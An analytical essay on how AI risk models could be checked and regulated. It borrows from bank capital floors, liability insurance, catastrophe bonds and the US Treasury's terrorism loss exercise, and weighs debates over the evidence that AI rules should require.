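Bank supervisors have checked risk models in several ways. For trading, they count the days when losses exceed the bank's estimate, and under the 1996 rules ten such days in 250 raised the capital requirement by a third. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, asked banks to model the same hypothetical portfolio, and their estimates of the capital it required ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. The European Central Bank then spent several years inspecting models at 65 banks and raised their risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%.

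The bluntest response was a floor, agreed in 2017, that stops a bank's own models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The floor penalizes a bank whose low estimate is right, but it limits how much any bank can gain by understating its risk.

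Koessler and colleagues worried that numerical limits on AI risk would encourage low estimates, and the German and American studies are good evidence that they would. AI regulators would also have less to check forecasts against than bank supervisors, who see thousands of defaults a year. AI regulators could still copy the floor by requiring some safeguards whatever the developer's model shows. The German interest rates suggest they could also compare the risk a company reports with its internal forecasts, or with how much insurance it tries to buy, since errors there would cost the company money.

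### Sharing models without publishing everything

Some details of a bioterrorism or cyberattack model would help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the broad findings and trusted technical bodies see detailed scenarios and parameters. Some participants in their workshop thought that sharing a model's structure would often be more useful than sharing its parameter values, which may be more sensitive.

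Withholding the parameters would work badly for most of the models in the AI debate, because their errors were in the parameters, and critics could find them only because the numbers were public. The dangerous part of a biological model is usually the method, such as how to carry out a particular step. The modeller can withhold that and still publish the estimated chance that a graduate student succeeds, which is roughly what Righetti did. If a number is itself sensitive, a regulator can hold the full file and let cleared outside reviewers work on it.

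Reviewers also need to be independent of the people they review. Jackson and colleagues report agreement that no organisation should both help a developer with a risk model and later audit it. They suggest considering assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

The advice to run several models side by side, known as an ensemble, follows the practice of weather forecasters, who give more weight to the models that have predicted best. AI modellers have no such track record, so they would have to weight their models equally or by judgement. Agreement among the models would also prove little if they shared inputs, such as estimates of uplift from the same panel or language model. An ensemble is most useful when its models disagree, because someone then has to find the assumption responsible.

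### Making somebody pay for a wrong estimate

Unlike most people who write risk models, insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. Weil (2026) bases a proposal on this in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil, a law professor, objects that developers will look for the most lenient auditor, as sellers of mortgage securities did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would pay the claims if it priced the risk too low, and would lose the customer if it priced the risk too high.

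Insurers have dealt with new technologies before. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment, which was then new. Insurers also covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses. They charge more when the evidence is thin, so an AI developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate.

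Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. According to the Institute for Law & AI, companies hid most attacks because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, so insurers had little idea how often attacks happened or what they cost. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the market took about twenty years to develop and never built the checks that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents first, because pricing depends on loss data. According to EconoFact, OpenAI reportedly couldn't buy as much cover for new AI risks in 2025 as it might need for the lawsuits it faced.

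A premium also understates the risk once the possible loss exceeds what the insurer can pay. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer with $1 billion would go bankrupt after paying a thousandth of the claim, so its expected loss is only $100,000, and a premium based on that figure would reflect a thousandth of the risk. Weil concedes this and relies on public oversight, shared liability among developers and government backing for the largest disasters. He adds that the same precautions, such as tighter containment, tend to reduce both small and large losses. This is plausible for cyberattacks but less certain for other dangers.

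Other proposals try to price the extreme risks directly. Trout (2024) wants a compulsory government scheme that would promise to cover disasters and charge developers according to their risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers collect interest but lose their money if a disaster happens. Each developer's interest rate would depend on an independent index of its safety. Someone would have to calculate the risk before setting a price, the government under Trout's scheme and the index's publisher under the other. Neither would face an insurer's losses for getting it wrong.

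### The Treasury's terrorism exercise

Insurers may be better at estimating the damage from a disaster than its probability, and the US government already uses them to estimate damage. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to share the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", which became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. In it, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks each insurer how much it would have to pay.

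In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates and the kinds of building hit, and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. The insurers estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. For one imaginary attack on nuclear plants, estimated total losses were more than $240 billion.

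*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. It notes that at least 90% of the relevant insurers reply and that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Lloyd's of London also runs scenario exercises, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the Treasury's 2017 call. Repeating the exercise every year also gives insurers practice with events that have never happened and teaches officials which questions produce usable answers.

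The Treasury's exercise covers the damage from an attack but not its probability. An estimate of $240 billion per attack therefore can't show whether a safeguard is worth its price, though it can show where losses would concentrate and whether insurers could survive them.

*Dark Speculation*, the more theoretical paper where Carpenter and colleagues first developed the idea, also has underwriters estimate probabilities. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have only imagined and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on past losses gives the last two groups a risk of zero. Each new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, where underwriters can estimate its probability. The paper's mathematical model supports keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. That makes sense, since people who have spent weeks making a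 disaster believable are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

Whether the exercise would transfer to AI depends on the scenario. Insurers can price a plane crash because they know which buildings and workers they cover near the crash site. A power cut caused by an AI-assisted cyberattack would be similar. For an engineered pandemic, much of the harm would be deaths that no commercial policy covers, and for a loss of control over AI, nobody knows what the scenario description should contain. Carpenter and his co-authors answer that AI disasters would often do familiar kinds of damage, and that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. The comparison is fair, but a market for terrorism insurance is not evidence that the loss estimates are accurate. The Treasury never certified an attack under the programme in its first two decades, so the estimates had not been tested by events.

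### How much to demand

Nobody can validate a model of a rare catastrophe in advance. To be 95% confident from observation alone that a disaster has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a regulator would need about 30,000 years without one. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can't be shown to be valid until it has been tested against outcomes, and that the purpose of the model is to avoid those outcomes.

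They propose validating parts of the model. A laboratory trial can test the share of novices who complete a step, as Active Site's did. A modeller can record the evidence for each assumption and revisit it when, for example, a much more capable AI system comes out or police document a new kind of attack. These checks don't prove the model's total, but they would have caught several of the errors described above. A regulator can act on a model whose parts have passed testing while still treating its total with suspicion.

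Demands for rigour can also obstruct regulators, because a company with many analysts can ask more questions than a small agency can answer. In 2006 the White House budget office proposed detailed standards for every federal risk assessment, and one critic called it an attempt to bog regulators down "in the name of transparency". Saltelli and colleagues, who favour transparency, report this complaint as a warning. They also cite the epidemiologist David Michaels's account of how industry played up uncertainty to hold off a stricter limit on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal.

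The best protection is to match the evidence required of a model to its weight in the decision, as drug regulators do under ICH M15. Deadlines also help, such as the 42 days Eisai had to respond to NICE's model. Regulators could also reasonably require anyone who disputes an agency's number to submit their own working model, so that the burden falls on both sides.

The broadest objection to requiring a high standard of proof for AI rules is that waiting for evidence is itself a policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced AI, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence is biased before anyone weighs it, because companies publish what makes them look good and researchers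 study what is easy to measure. A technology can also look safe until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine flights.

They also describe a playbook that industries used to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. They invite readers to guess which of three calls for caution is about AI, and it is hard to tell. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

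The guessing game shows only that good and bad calls for caution use the same words. Someone who asked for more evidence about a false alarm would have sounded just like the tobacco doctor. Green's "always" is also too strong, since regulators ask for proof about drugs every day, and in that case the company that wants to sell the drug bears the delay.

Casper and his co-authors usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents and let outsiders review them. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Casper and colleagues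 criticise sharply, makes a similar distinction, asking for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Their complaint that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to AI and technology companies is fair, but it doesn't weaken the article's distinction.

Process rules can be expensive. Casper and his co-authors call the extra paperwork from a registration rule "practically negligible", which is believable for a few companies that spend billions on computing. But California's own consultants put the first-year cost of the state's cybersecurity audits, also a process rule, at about $2 billion because the audits covered thousands of ordinary businesses. The case for process rules is strongest where they apply to a handful of large developers.

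Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent in court may use the document, so a developer that models its risks honestly can end up worse off than one that never assessed them. Casper and colleagues would require every large developer to keep such records, give regulators the unredacted versions and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its rivals. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it. The two proposals are compatible if the law protects reporting a risk but not deciding to ignore it. A developer could then give regulators an alarming risk model without being penalized for disclosing it, but would still have to explain in court why it released the system despite the risk.
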